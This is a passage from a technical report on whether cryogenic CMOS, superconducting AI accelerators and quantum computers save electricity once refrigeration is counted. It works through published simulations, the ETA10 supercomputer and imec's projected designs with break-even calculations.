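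Each switching event uses an energy proportional to CV², at any temperature, so a cold chip saves switching energy mainly by running at a lower voltage. Suppose leakage makes up a share ℓ of the warm chip's energy use and disappears completely in the cold. The cold chip then breaks even when

(1 − ℓ) × (V<sub>cold</sub>/V<sub>warm</sub>)² × (1 + S) = 1

To break even, logic with negligible leakage has to run at a voltage lower by a factor of √(1 + S), which is 3.3 for an S of 10 and 4.6 for an S of 20. A chip that runs at 0.7 volts warm would therefore need to run at 0.21 volts for an S of 10, or 0.15 volts for an S of 20. Halving its electricity use, including cooling, would require 0.15 or 0.11 volts, respectively. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the break-even voltage would be 0.35 volts.

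Simulated processors have not reached such voltages. Saligram and colleagues redesigned an Arm Cortex-A53, a small processor core, for 100 K and found that at 0.4 volts it matched the speed of the room-temperature version at 0.8 volts. It did up to 3.7 times as much work per watt, not counting the power used for cooling. To break even with that gain, a refrigerator at 100 K would need an S of 2.7, or 74% of Carnot efficiency. The best machines at 77 K reach about 29%.

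Cooling only to 150 K looks more promising. At that temperature, the same core did up to four times as much work per watt as a room-temperature version running at the same speed on 0.6 volts. Synopsys, a chip-design software company, also reports from simulations that circuits running below 0.5 volts at −120°C (153 K) or colder can use a quarter of the power or less. At 150 K, the Carnot minimum is only 1 watt of refrigerator power per watt of heat removed, so a fourfold reduction in chip power would break even with a refrigerator at 33% of Carnot efficiency. The best machines at 77 K are slightly less efficient than that, so a net saving would require a better refrigerator or a better chip.

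Going well below 0.4 volts is hard because transistors differ slightly in threshold, the voltage at which they switch on. Saligram and colleagues' simulated transistors still switch at 0.2 volts and 77 K, but their sharper switching makes leakage more sensitive to these differences. With a typical threshold spread of 30 millivolts, leakage at 0.3 volts varied about 10,000-fold between cold transistors and tenfold between warm ones. The leakiest of a chip's billions of transistors could use up much of the energy saving.

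SRAM, the fast memory on a processor chip, is even more sensitive. It stores each bit in a pair of circuits that hold each other's state, and small mismatches between them can flip the bit. In the simulations, cells with very low thresholds became unreliable at 0.2 volts. Cells with the normal room-temperature threshold worked down to 0.3 volts, which cuts switching energy by a factor of 5.4 compared with 0.7 volts. *Generic Cryo-CMOS Device Modeling and EDACompatible Platform for Reliable Cryogenic IC Design* (2022) cites a similar result, an SRAM cell redesigned for 77 K that uses 80% less power at the same speed. Either cell would use at least twice as much electricity as a room-temperature one once cooling is counted.

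### Processors and caches

The most complete designs come from a group at Seoul National University, which published designs for a cold memory, cache and processor core in 2019 and 2020. Min's dissertation brings them together. It assumes that a cooler uses 9.65 joules of electricity to remove each joule of heat (S = 9.65). This figure comes from a survey of 235 coolers and is slightly more favourable than the best rating in the earlier table of refrigerators. At that rate, a cold part has to use 10.65 times less energy than its room-temperature equivalent to break even.

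Cooling a conventional core to 77 K without redesigning it raises total electricity use, including cooling, nearly ninefold in Min's model of an Intel desktop core. Switching accounts for 83% of that core's power, and the cold does not reduce it. The group therefore designed CryoCore, a narrower core with fewer and smaller internal units. Its low-power version runs at 0.43 volts and 4.5 gigahertz and performs about as well as the Intel-type core. It uses 0.70 watts, or 2.93% of the Intel-type core's 24 watts, and cooling brings the total to 7.5 watts.

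On those figures, the cold core has a net gain of 3.2. But most of the saving comes from the simpler design, which also works at room temperature. A warm CryoCore uses 5.5 watts at 4 gigahertz, so cooling it raises its electricity use per clock cycle by about 20%. The warm core runs a single program more slowly, which matters for some jobs, but AI work divides well among many cores, so an operator could use more warm ones.

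The model also starts from an old chip. Its warm cores run at 1.25 volts, and lowering that to 0.43 volts cuts switching energy by a factor of 8.4. Starting from 0.8 volts, as in Saligram and colleagues' warm core, would cut it by a factor of only 3.5. Ordinary chips now run at lower voltages, so they already have some of the savings that cooling once offered.

Liquid-nitrogen cooling works out worse for a GPU than for CryoCore. If a Rubin GPU could run at half its present voltage without losing speed, its power draw would fall from an assumed 2 kilowatts to 500 watts. With an S of 10, cooling would add 5 kilowatts, for a total of 5.5. *SupeRBNN* (2023), a study of superconducting neural-network hardware, puts the energy efficiency of CMOS at 77 K at only about 1.5 times that at room temperature. If that figure excludes cooling, a 77 K chip with the same S would need about seven times as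 much electricity as a room-temperature one.

Caches, which keep recently used data on the processor chip, do better. In Min's warm baseline, leakage in the two larger cache levels accounts for 83% of all cache energy. By the formula above, a memory with that much leakage breaks even when its voltage falls by a factor of only 1.4, if S is 10. Min's cold cache uses 6.2% of the warm cache's energy, or 66% once cooling is counted. Most of the cold cache is made of a denser type of cell that stores charge on a transistor. These cells are useless at room temperature because they lose their data within microseconds.

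The benefit of cooling a cache depends on how heavily the processor uses it. In *Is the Future Cold or Tall?*, Hankin, Pentecost and colleagues (2023) simulated a 16-megabyte cache at 77 K while the processor ran a molecular-dynamics program. The cache's power fell more than fiftyfold before counting the energy used for cooling, and by more than half after counting it. Across a wider set of programs, the cold cache beat room-temperature alternatives only where the processor used it lightly. AI chips use their on-chip memory heavily, so they are a poor match for cold caches.

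Cooling also makes sense for owners who need speed, even if the machine uses more electricity. Min's faster CryoCore reaches 6.1 gigahertz for the same wall-plug power as the Intel-type core, and with cold memory it runs single programs 65% faster on average. Silicon also conducts heat several times better in the cold, so designers could stack chips more closely without overheating them.

### Why memory may gain more

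DRAM, the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to read and rewrite every bit many times a second, a process called refresh. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) projected that refresh would use nearly half the power of a 64-gigabit DRAM chip. The charge leaks much more slowly in the cold. One embedded memory chip kept its data for an average of 112 microseconds at 300 K and 67 seconds at 4.2 K, according to *Cryogenic quasi-static embedded DRAM for energy-efficient compute-in-memory applications* (2023).

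Ordinary DRAM also works when cold. *Cryogenic Memory Technologies* (2021) describes tests between 80 and 160 K in which a significant number of chips kept working perfectly. Min's group cooled standard memory modules to about 160 K and raised their maximum data rate setting from 2,666 to 3,333 megahertz. A chip designed for the cold would need changes because capacitors and the amplifiers that read them behave differently at low temperatures, as *Emerging memory technologies at room/cryogenic temperature* (2026) notes.

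In Min's model, cooling a standard DRAM chip to 77 K cuts its power to 43.5% of its room-temperature level. Also halving the supply and threshold voltages cuts it to 9.2%, which is almost exactly break-even once cooling is counted. The average over a set of test programs was 6%, a net gain of about 1.6 times after cooling, but that average included programs that rarely used memory. Without them it was 12.7%, and the cold memory, including its cooling, used a third more electricity than the warm memory.

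The table lists these results and the net gain at both ends of the realistic range of S. All figures come from simulation.

| Cold design at 77 K | Reduction before cooling | Net gain at S = 10 | Net gain at S = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption circuit, 28 nm | 1.6 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Redesigned SRAM cell | 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| CryoCore, compared with the same core warm | 7.8 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| CryoCore, compared with an Intel-type core | 34 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
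| Cache | 16 | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| DRAM, typical use | 11 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| DRAM, average of test programs | 17 | 1.5 | 0.79 |

The Seoul group's best-known result, from *Cryogenic computer architecture modeling with memory-side case studies* (2019), is that cold DRAM could cut a data centre's power cost by 8.4%. The scheme moves the most heavily used data into cold memory, which makes up 7% of the total. Cooling all the DRAM would save 13.8%. However, the model's conventional data centre uses 0.94 watts for ordinary cooling and power supply for each watt of computing. At a modern site that uses 0.2 watts, cooling all the DRAM would save about 5%, and with an S of 20 it would increase electricity use.

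AI needs data from memory much faster than the group's test programs did. They fetched no more than about 6 gigabytes a second, while a Rubin GPU's memory delivers 22 terabytes a second. At such rates, switching uses far more energy than leakage or refresh. Halving the voltage cuts switching energy to a quarter, so with an S of 10, a busy cold memory would use 2.75 times as much electricity as a warm one, including cooling. Cold DRAM is better suited to data that a system must keep ready but seldom reads, such as the weights of rarely used models.

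DRAM cooled to 77 K could also serve a superconducting processor. Rambus' *The case for cold DRAM in the data center* reports company researcher Sally McKee's view that DRAM at 77 K offers most of the benefits of DRAM at 4 K, including negligible leakage, at a much lower cooling cost. Imec's proposed superconducting computer keeps its main memory at 77 K.

### The ETA10

ETA Systems, a spin-off of the American supercomputer maker Control Data, sold computers of this kind. It delivered its first ETA10 in December 1986. The cold models held their processors in liquid nitrogen, with two processor boards in each insulated tank, and a separate refrigeration plant supplied the nitrogen. As many as 2,000 chips ran below 90 K, according to *The ETA10 liquid-nitrogen-cooled supercomputer system*, the company's technical account.

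Control Data needed a faster and cheaper machine to compete with Cray and several Japanese firms. The usual high-speed transistors used too much power and space, while CMOS was denser and cheaper but slow. Bondurant (2020), in *VHSIC and The First CMOS and Only Cryogenically Cooled Super Computer*, reports that a basic CMOS gate took 860 picoseconds to switch at room temperature and 480 in liquid nitrogen, making it 1.8 times as fast.

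ETA also sold air-cooled versions of the same design, which allows a rough comparison of complete machines. The faster air-cooled model had a clock cycle of 19 nanoseconds and the slower nitrogen-cooled model had one of 10.5, again a factor of 1.8. The faster nitrogen-cooled model reached 7 nanoseconds, so something besides the gain in gate speed must have helped, perhaps the selection of faster chips.

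None of this amounts to an energy saving. If the cold chips ran at the same voltage as the warm ones, each operation used about the same energy, and the refrigerator used additional electricity. ETA sold 27 machines, seven of them nitrogen-cooled by Bondurant's count. Control Data closed the company in April 1989, which Bondurant blames on the late delivery of the Unix operating system rather than on the cooling.

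### DARPA's five-megawatt example

In slides from July 2025, Joshi uses the ETA10 to consider whether supercomputing has a cryogenic future. The slides replace a 5-megawatt data centre with a 111-kilowatt cold machine. That 45-fold reduction is what it would take for the nitrogen bill to match the old electricity bill, not a forecast of savings. Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat takes $4.50 of nitrogen, which is 45 times the 10-cent price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity.

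If the chips achieved only the tenfold improvement that the slides attribute to cold CMOS, they would give off 500 kilowatts of heat. The nitrogen would then cost nearly $20 million a year, compared with $4.4 million for the electricity it was meant to save.

The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the nitrogen is bought. An on-site refrigerator that recycled the nitrogen would use 10 to 20 watts for each watt of heat it removed. The 111-kilowatt machine would then draw 1.2 to 2.3 megawatts including cooling, and its electricity would cost $1.1 million to $2 million a year. Its net gain would be 2.1 to 4.1. The operator would also have to buy the refrigerators, about ten of the largest neon machine in the earlier table, and supply extra cooling for heat that leaks in from the room.

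Buying liquid nitrogen has one advantage for a site that can't get a bigger grid connection, because the supplier's plant, not the site, uses the electricity needed to make it. But the site would need about 48 tonnes a day.

DARPA's low-temperature logic programme, *LTLT*, aims to demonstrate processors with 25 times the performance per unit of power at 77 K, and to explore new circuits that could reach 45 times. With on-site refrigeration, the 25-fold goal would give a net gain of 1.2 to 2.3 times. Meeting it would take a power reduction about seven times larger than Saligram and colleagues found in programme-funded simulations of an Arm core at 100 K.

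## Computer models of superconducting AI systems

Nobody has built a superconducting computer big enough to run a modern AI model, so estimates for complete systems come from simulation. Designers start with figures for single junctions and wires, use these to calculate the speed and energy use of multipliers and memories, and then run AI programs on a model of the whole machine. In most of these models, the cold processor saves a lot of energy, but the memory that supplies its data is modeled much less completely.

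### The 2019 case for superconducting accelerators

*A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (Tannu, Das and colleagues, 2019) uses bitcoin mining as its test case because mining needs almost no memory. A miner computes the same function repeatedly with slightly different inputs until the result starts with enough zeros. The paper models a published CMOS mining chip, Goldstrike 1, in reciprocal quantum logic (RQL), with 300 watts of refrigeration per watt of heat. The direct conversion did 10.6 times as much work per joule as the original. Redesigning the adders and registers to suit superconducting gates, and adding a spare stage to cover for faulty ones, raised this to 12.2 times.

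The paper's headline figure is a 46-fold gain in efficiency over Goldstrike. It comes from lowering the junctions' critical current from 38 to 10 microamps, which cuts switching energy in proportion, and letting the spare stage take over if another fails. But Mukhanov put the practical minimum at about 100 microamps. At that current, the gain would be 4.6-fold, or about 1.5-fold over the Antminer S9, a commercial miner three times as efficient as Goldstrike. Each superconducting mining chip would give off only about 74 microwatts of heat at 4 K, so it would take 13 million of them to use 1 kilowatt of cooling at that temperature.

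The same paper explains why AI is harder than mining. With cooling included, a 64-bit multiplication takes 0.25 picojoules in superconducting logic and 2.4 in CMOS, but reading a 64-bit number from a register takes 0.05 picojoules in both. Sending one bit between room temperature and 4 K takes 3,712 picojoules, over 900 times the 4 picojoules assumed earlier for fetching a bit from memory beside a GPU. Such a link would draw 650 kilowatts if it carried data at the full memory speed of a Rubin GPU.

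### SuperNPU

Ishida and colleagues' *SuperNPU* (2020) was the first detailed model of a superconducting AI chip. The modelled chip is a grid of multipliers that pass data to their neighbours, much like Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). In their comparison, SuperNPU ran at 52.6 gigahertz and the TPU at 0.7, and SuperNPU was on average 23 times as fast on six image-recognition networks.

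*SMART* (Zokaee and Jiang, 2021) gives SuperNPU's power as 1.9 watts, against 40 for the TPU. Before cooling, SuperNPU does about 480 times as much work per joule. Refrigeration that uses 400 watts for each watt of heat removed raises its power to about 760 watts, 19 times the TPU's, and eliminates nearly all of the advantage. *Superconductor Computing for Neural Networks* (2021), by SuperNPU's design team, reports a 1.23-fold gain with cooling included.

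SuperNPU was compared with an old chip, the TPU. Based on peak figures, the TPU uses 0.89 picojoules for a multiplication and addition, while the Rubin GPU uses 0.08 with 4-bit numbers. Even if Rubin needed four times as much energy for 8-bit numbers, SuperNPU would use more than twice as much electricity as Rubin.

The 1.9-watt figure also excludes the link to main memory. SuperNPU can fetch 300 gigabytes of data a second. If the memory were at room temperature, the link described by Tannu and colleagues would draw 8.9 kilowatts at that rate, nearly twelve times as much as the processor and its cooling combined.

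SuperNPU's on-chip memory slows it down too. The memory is made of shift registers, which move bits along in order, so the processor often has to wait for the bit it needs to reach the end. Zokaee and Jiang found that this limits SuperNPU to 40% of its peak speed when it processes many images together and 16% when it processes one. On single images, it is only 8.6 times as fast as the TPU. If it still draws 1.9 watts, it uses about 2.2 times as much electricity per image as the TPU once cooling is counted.

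Their alternative, SMART, replaces most of the shift registers with 28 megabytes of CMOS memory at 4 K, connected by superconducting wires. In their simulation, it is 2.2 times as fast as SuperNPU on batches of images and uses 71% less energy. They also report that it uses 1.6% of the TPU's energy, cooling included, but this can't be right. The CMOS memory leaks 102 milliwatts, or 41 watts with cooling, which is slightly more than the whole TPU draws. Since SMART is about 51 times as fast as the TPU, leakage alone uses 2% of the TPU's energy per image. Applying the 71% saving to SuperNPU's published 1.23-fold gain in energy efficiency over the TPU gives a more believable gain of about 4-fold.

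Some of the model's building blocks exist. *Towards Cryogenic Superconductor Classical/Quantum Computing from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Inoue, 2026) lists a SuperNPU prototype with four processing elements that ran at 34 gigahertz on 0.711 milliwatts, or 2.6 femtojoules per operation. Including cooling by a refrigerator as efficient as CERN's, each operation would use 0.6 picojoules, 15 times what Rubin uses for a 4-bit operation. The full design assumes a more efficient logic family than the prototype's and much smaller junctions. An early version would cover 283 square millimetres with 28-nanometre features, but the team's chips have 1-micrometre junctions, and at that scale the same layout would cover about a third of a square metre. *SuperSFQ* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) also says that earlier designs lacked a reliable clocking scheme at high frequency.

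### Imec's logic and memory

Imec's designs use a newer logic family and a denser memory, both described in *Superconducting Pulse Conserving Logic and Josephson-SRAM* (Herr, Josephsen and Herr, 2023). Pulse-conserving logic (PCL) is named for its gates, which have as many outputs as inputs and send each incoming pulse to one output. In a two-input gate, the first pulse to arrive leaves by one output and the second, if there is one, leaves by the other. The first output therefore computes OR, since it gives a pulse if either input had one, and the second computes AND, since it gives a pulse only if both did.

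A positive pulse marks a signal's change to 1 and a negative pulse its change to 0, so a gate uses switching energy only when its data changes. Every signal travels on two wires, one of which carries its opposite, so a designer can invert it by swapping the wires, whereas inversion took extra time in older pulse logic. The second wire requires more junctions, but ordinary chip-design software can lay out the circuits with small changes.

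The memory, Josephson SRAM, stores a bit as one flux quantum in either of two small loops. Each cell takes up about 2 square micrometres and has eight junctions, four to hold and read the bit and four to carry the address signals. The projected density is 4 megabytes per square centimetre, which is 600 times that of older superconducting memory of this kind, but ordinary SRAM holds about 450 megabytes in the same area.

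The paper estimates that, counting 325 watts of cooling for each watt the circuits use, a superconducting 16-bit multiplier would do 69 operations per picojoule, about 22 times the 3.1 of the multipliers in a later Google TPU. It predicts a gain of up to 100 times for a whole system, because superconducting wires save energy on communication, but notes that the system's performance will depend on the link to cold DRAM.

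### Sixty-four processors at 4 K

*A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) models a machine for large language models built from these parts. The machine has 64 processors at 4 K in an eight-by-eight grid. Each processor is a stack of chips with one layer of multipliers, several layers of Josephson memory and a base that controls the stack and connects it to its neighbours. Copper wires on a glass bridge connect the processors to two terabytes of standard DRAM at 77 K.

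Each processor does 2.45 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, about two and a half times as much as the H100. The paper says this takes more than 400,000 multipliers of about 8,000 junctions each. That many multipliers would need 3.2 billion junctions, but the chip has room for about 580 million. Around 51,000 multipliers would fit and would reach the stated speed, so the error seems to be in the multiplier count, not the speed. The 4.19 gigabytes of shared cache need about 1,050 square centimetres of Josephson memory, or one and a half standard wafers.

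The model works out whether arithmetic or data movement limits each step of a program, then adds up the times. In these calculations, the superconducting machine trained three GPT models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as 64 H100s. It ran inference 9 to 11 times as fast, because generating text depends more on memory and communication than training does.

These are speeds. Kundu and colleagues leave the power breakdown to later work, so their results don't show whether the machine would save energy.

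The speeds also depend on far more memory bandwidth than the design provides. The DRAM link carries 30 terabytes a second, or 0.47 per processor, which is a seventh of what an H100 gets from its own memory. The comparisons assume 16 per processor, 34 times what the design provides. With Llama-405B, a large open language model, the superconducting machine takes 8.8 seconds to answer a set of requests at 0.5 terabytes a second per processor and 0.52 seconds at 32. Interpolation gives about 0.65 seconds at 16. With the design's own bandwidth, the machine would therefore be 13 or 14 times slower than in the published comparison, and slower than the H100s.

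The H100 is also no longer the leading GPU. A Rubin GPU has a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, which is 6.6 times that of an H100 and more than Kundu and colleagues assume for each of their processors. If GPU speed rose in proportion to bandwidth, the superconducting system's lead in inference would shrink from 9–11 times to 1.4–1.7 times. Rubin can also use 4-bit weights, which need a quarter of the memory traffic of the 16-bit weights assumed in the model.

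Memory capacity is another limit. According to the paper, serving 128 users at once with Llama-405B would nearly fill the 5 terabytes of memory on 64 H100s. The paper presents this as a constraint on the GPUs, but the superconducting machine has only 2 terabytes.

### Moving data between temperatures

Kundu and colleagues don't estimate how much heat the copper wires conduct from the DRAM to the processors, but they give the wires' dimensions. There are 20,000 wires towards the processors, each 6.2 micrometres wide, and 10,000 back, each 62 micrometres wide. All are 0.5 micrometres thick, with a copper section 30 millimetres long. The total cross-section A is 0.37 square millimetres. Taking copper's thermal conductivity k as 400 watts per metre per kelvin, about its value at room temperature, the heat flow is

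kAΔT/L = 400 × 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ × 73/0.03 ≈ 0.36 watts

The paper gives conflicting figures for how much data these wires carry. It gives 1 gigabit a second for each wire, so the 20,000 incoming wires would carry 20 terabits a second, but it lists their total as 20 terabytes a second, eight times as much. If the gigabit figure is correct, the baseline link needs eight times as many wires to reach that total. The table gives the heat conducted to 4 K in both cases, assuming that designers add bandwidth by adding wires.

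| Bandwidth per processor | Total bandwidth | Heat at 1 gigabyte/s per wire | Heat at 1 gigabit/s per wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 TB/s (baseline) | 30 TB/s | 0.36 W | 2.9 W |
| 16 TB/s (assumed in the results) | 1,024 TB/s | 12 W | 99 W |

Imec's projections imply that the 64 processors would give off only about 8 watts. Conducted heat would add 5% to 37% to that at the baseline, and at the bandwidth behind the published speeds it would exceed the heat from the processors. The thermal conductivity is uncertain, since thin films conduct less than pure bulk copper, but the estimate also leaves out the power needed to send the signals and the return conductors, which could triple the conducted heat. Space would also be a problem. At the paper's spacing, the baseline wires laid side by side would be 1.5 metres across, and 34 times as many would be 51 metres across. These widths would be divided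 among the layers of the bridge, and faster signals would need fewer wires.

The bridge still brings much less heat into the 4 K stage than a cable from room temperature would. Holmes (2026), in *Large-scale Superconductor Electronics*, lists a coaxial cable that carries 10 gigabits a second and brings in 31 milliwatts, or 3.1 picojoules per bit. Imec's wires bring in at most about 0.012 picojoules per bit. With an S of 325 (325 joules of electricity to remove each joule of heat), removing the cable's heat takes about 1,000 picojoules of electricity per bit, and removing the bridge's heat takes at most about 4.

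However, the bridge works only if the DRAM is cold, and keeping it cold takes a lot of electricity. Suppose fetching a bit at 77 K takes 4 picojoules, the figure assumed for a GPU's memory. A refrigerator with an S of 10 raises this to 44 picojoules. A whole Rubin GPU, drawing 2 kilowatts with its memory running at full speed, uses 11 picojoules per bit fetched. In work limited by memory, the cold DRAM alone would therefore use four times as much electricity as the whole GPU. In Min's model, cooling a standard DRAM chip cuts its power to 43.5% of its original level. If that saving held at full speed, the DRAM would use 19 picojoules per bit, which is still more than the GPU uses.

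The power needed to move data would greatly reduce the advantage of Kundu and colleagues' machine. Supplying 1,024 terabytes a second would take 360 kilowatts at 4 picojoules per bit, while 64 H100s are rated at 45 kilowatts in total. If inference kept the memory fully busy, the machine would be 9 to 11 times as fast on eight times the power, so it would do 1.1 to 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy as GPUs that are already out of date. Training reuses data more, so its efficiency would fall less.

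### The 500-kilowatt projection

In June 2024 imec described a much larger machine, a shoebox-sized stack of about 100 boards. It would do 20 exaflops (2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second) with 16-bit numbers, give off 1 kilowatt at low temperature and draw the equivalent of 500 kilowatts at room temperature, or 40 teraflops per watt. An H100 does 0.99 petaflops on 700 watts, or 1.4 teraflops per watt, so imec's machine would be 28 times as efficient.

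imec's lead over Rubin depends on the numerical precision used. If Rubin trained a quarter as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 4-bit ones, it would do 4.4 teraflops per watt and imec's lead would be ninefold. Rubin probably slows down more than that, but it is unlikely to be less efficient than the H100, so the lead should be between 9-fold and 28-fold. The start-up Snowcap Compute claims a 25-fold gain for its planned superconducting chips, also in that range.

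AI often doesn't need 16-bit numbers, though. Imec also rates the machine at 80 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, but that counts multiplications by zero that the machine skips. Without them, the rating would be about 40 exaflops, or 80 teraflops per watt. Rubin achieves 17.5 teraflops per watt in 4-bit training and 25 in inference, so for a job that can use either format, imec's machine is only 3 to 5 times as efficient. Imec could presumably add 4-bit arithmetic, but GPUs will have improved by then too. If the present CMOS trend continued for ten more years, even the 16-bit lead would shrink to a factor of between 0.6 and 3.

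Imec does not itemise the 500 kilowatts. In their 2021 slides, Herr and Herr gave the same 20 exaflops and 1 kilowatt of heat but only 325 kilowatts of electricity, which covers only the refrigerator. The extra 175 kilowatts might allow for a less efficient refrigerator, since the one at Karlsruhe would need 440 kilowatts. It might instead cover some of the other equipment: the DRAM and its cooling, the microwave source that powers the logic, the room-temperature computers and network, and the pumps for cooling water.

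The unexplained 175 kilowatts isn't enough to run the DRAM. If each of the 100 boards had the 30 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth in Kundu and colleagues' baseline, the memory would give off 96 kilowatts of heat at 77 K when fully busy and draw 1.06 megawatts with its refrigerator. With Min's saving for standard DRAM, it would draw 460 kilowatts. Adding the 4 K refrigerator brings the machine to between 0.8 and 1.4 megawatts, and cuts its lead over Rubin from a factor of at least 9 to at least 3. If all of the 175 kilowatts went to memory, it would support about 5 terabytes a second per board, a sixth of the baseline.

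The limit of one kilowatt of heat at 4 K is also tight. Twenty exaflops is 10¹⁹ multiplications and as many additions a second, which would release about 450 watts at 4 K by the 2023 estimate for imec's multiplier. The other 550 watts have to cover the caches, the switches between processors, losses in the clock network and heat from the memory link.

That estimate depends on very small switching energies. Imec quotes 0.02 attojoules per switch, which corresponds to a critical current of about 10 microamps. Tannu and colleagues' figure of 46 is based on the same low current. The RQL shift register measured in 2011 used 0.12 attojoules. If imec's junctions used that much, the multipliers alone would give off 2.7 kilowatts, and cooling them would take about 870 kilowatts.

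Other figures from imec differ. *Superconducting Array of Arrays for Acceleration of Transformers* (Perumkunnil, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2024) gives more than 50 trillion operations per second per watt, while imec's article of the same month gives more than 100 trillion. According to the paper, the links to 77 K memory and to room temperature still need investigation. Another of Herr and Herr's slides shows a machine that releases the same 1 kilowatt of heat at low temperature but performs 1 exaflop instead of 20, with no explanation for the difference.

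Herr and Herr's slides also compare the power of superconducting and NVIDIA systems from 10 petaflops to 100 exaflops. As the machine grows, S falls from 5,500 to 250 and the gain rises from 7 to 160. The gain times S is always about 40,000, so the comparison assumes a device-level reduction of about 40,000-fold at every size, with nothing left at room temperature. At an S of 325 the gain is 124, but by the net gain formula it would fall to 9 if a tenth of the original energy use stayed at room temperature.

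The table applies the formula to imec's cold kilowatt and to Rubin, using the 4.4 teraflops per watt estimated above for 16-bit work, which gives a device-level reduction of about 4,600-fold. Everything except the memory is in the 4 K stage. The last column assumes an S of 10 at 77 K and Min's 43.5% power figure. Neither case includes the link.

| Memory's share of the GPU's energy | Net gain, memory at room temperature | Net gain, memory at 77 K |
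|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| One third | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The room-temperature column shows better results, but ordinary cables can't achieve them. A coaxial link would use about 250 times as much electricity as the memory itself, so even if memory accounted for only 5% of electricity use, the link would turn the gain into a twelvefold loss. With the cold memory, imec's machine would save energy only on work that does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. To stay busy at the baseline bandwidth, Kundu and colleagues' processors need about 5,200 operations per byte, compared with about 300 for an H100.

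None of the hardware is close to this scale. According to Holmes, the largest superconducting logic circuit so far has nearly a million junctions, whereas one of imec's multiplier chips would need about 400 million. His table from October 2025 lists no demonstrated circuit size for pulse-conserving logic. Imec has made and measured only the components, including wires 50 nanometres wide and junctions 210 nanometres across.

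### Models from 2026

Two newer designs reduce memory traffic by changing how the computer works. *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) models SPINIC, a chip whose artificial neurons exchange pulses and store the strengths of their connections where they use them. Before cooling, SPINIC performs 93,184 billion connection updates a second per watt, 144 times as many as Tianjic, a CMOS chip from 2020. If cooling multiplies SPINIC's power use by 300 and Tianjic's includes ordinary data-centre overhead, the figures fall to 311 billion for SPINIC and 474 billion for Tianjic. The paper calls the factor of 300 deliberately exaggerated, but it is normal for a large helium plant and optimistic for a small one. A version of SPINIC without bias resistors would reach 8,962 billion with cooling included, 19 times Tianjic's figure.

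In *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic*, Kamal and Pedram (2026) designed an image generator that represents each number by how often a 1 appears in a long stream of bits. A simple gate can then replace an adder, so the largest version they compare with a conventional binary design needs 6.2 million junctions instead of 321 million. The weights are built into the circuit, and the chip exchanges data with warmer memory only when it starts and finishes each image, which cuts the traffic from 28 terabits a second to 21 gigabits.

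The circuit is slower because it has to average 4,096 clock cycles to get one result. Kamal and Pedram say a standard 4 K cooler could handle the heat, but they don't compare the chip's electricity use with a GPU's. As a rough estimate, if a quarter of the junctions switched in each cycle, using 0.21 attojoules each, an image would take about 1.4 nanojoules at 4 K, or 330 nanojoules with a refrigerator like CERN's. The network needs roughly 100,000 ordinary operations per image, which would take 4 nanojoules at Rubin's peak efficiency. Even at a tenth of that efficiency, a GPU would use about an eighth as much electricity as the superconducting chip. The images are also very simple, showing clothing in 14 by 14 pixels. When Kamal and Pedram tried small grey photographs of animals and vehicles, none of their models produced recognisable objects. Making the weights programmable, so that one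 chip could run different models, would raise the junction count to between 31 and 75 million.

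## The power that quantum computers draw, metered and projected

The quantum computers now in service draw roughly 7 to 30 kilowatts each, and nearly as much when idle as when working. Projections for machines big enough to be useful run from about 100 kilowatts to more than 100 megawatts. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much electricity controlling each qubit will take.

### Machines in service

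*First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (Mansfield, Echavarria and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-qubit superconducting machine at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. The machine needs electricity for its control electronics, helium pumps, air conditioning and cooling water. Its power draw peaks at 30 kilowatts while the refrigerator is cooling down from room temperature. By comparison, one cabinet of a large conventional supercomputer can draw 140 kilowatts.

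Google's 53-qubit Sycamore drew about 26 kilowatts during its best-known experiment, in 2019. According to *Estimating the Energy Requirements to Operate a Cryptanalytically Relevant Quantum Computer* (Parker and Vermeer, 2023), the refrigerator's compressor used about 10 kilowatts, another 10 to 13 went to chilling the water that cooled the compressor and pumps, and the electronics used 3.

The chilled water therefore took at least as much electricity as the compressor. The specific power (S) figures given earlier for pulse tubes include only the compressor, so S for Sycamore would have been about twice as high with the chilled water included. The Leibniz machine also needs cool water, at 15 to 25°C, whereas many supercomputer racks can use water at 45°C, which outdoor air can cool without a chiller.

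*Is quantum computing green?* (Jaschke and Montangero, 2022) gives a second figure for Sycamore, 15 kilowatts. The two figures differ by about as much power as the water chiller used, so the lower one may leave the chiller out. The paper also gives an upper limit of 7.4 kilowatts for a trapped-ion machine that fills two racks.

D-Wave's Advantage, a quantum annealer, draws 25 kilowatts. An annealer searches for good solutions to optimisation problems by settling into a low-energy state, and it cannot run general quantum programs.

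| Machine | Qubits | Power | Watts per qubit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibniz Supercomputing Centre | 20 | 30 kW (peak) | 1,500 |
| Google Sycamore | 53 | 26 kW | 490 |
| D-Wave Advantage | over 5,000 | 25 kW | 5 |

D-Wave's machine has about a hundred times as many qubits as Sycamore and uses no more power. Parker and Vermeer point out that a dilution refrigerator draws essentially the same power however many qubits it holds.

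### Why an idle machine draws full power

The compressor pumps helium at a constant rate to remove heat that leaks in from the room, and the qubits add almost nothing to that heat. Santos and colleagues calculated the energy a 100-qubit machine would use to run a quantum Fourier transform, a step in many quantum algorithms, 1,024 times. The machine uses spin qubits, each of which stores its state in the spin of one electron in silicon. Setting up the qubits, running the gates and reading the results would take about 0.12 millijoules. The whole machine would use 1.3 megajoules in the same time, ten billion times as much. Refrigeration accounts for 88% of that and the control instruments for nearly all the rest.

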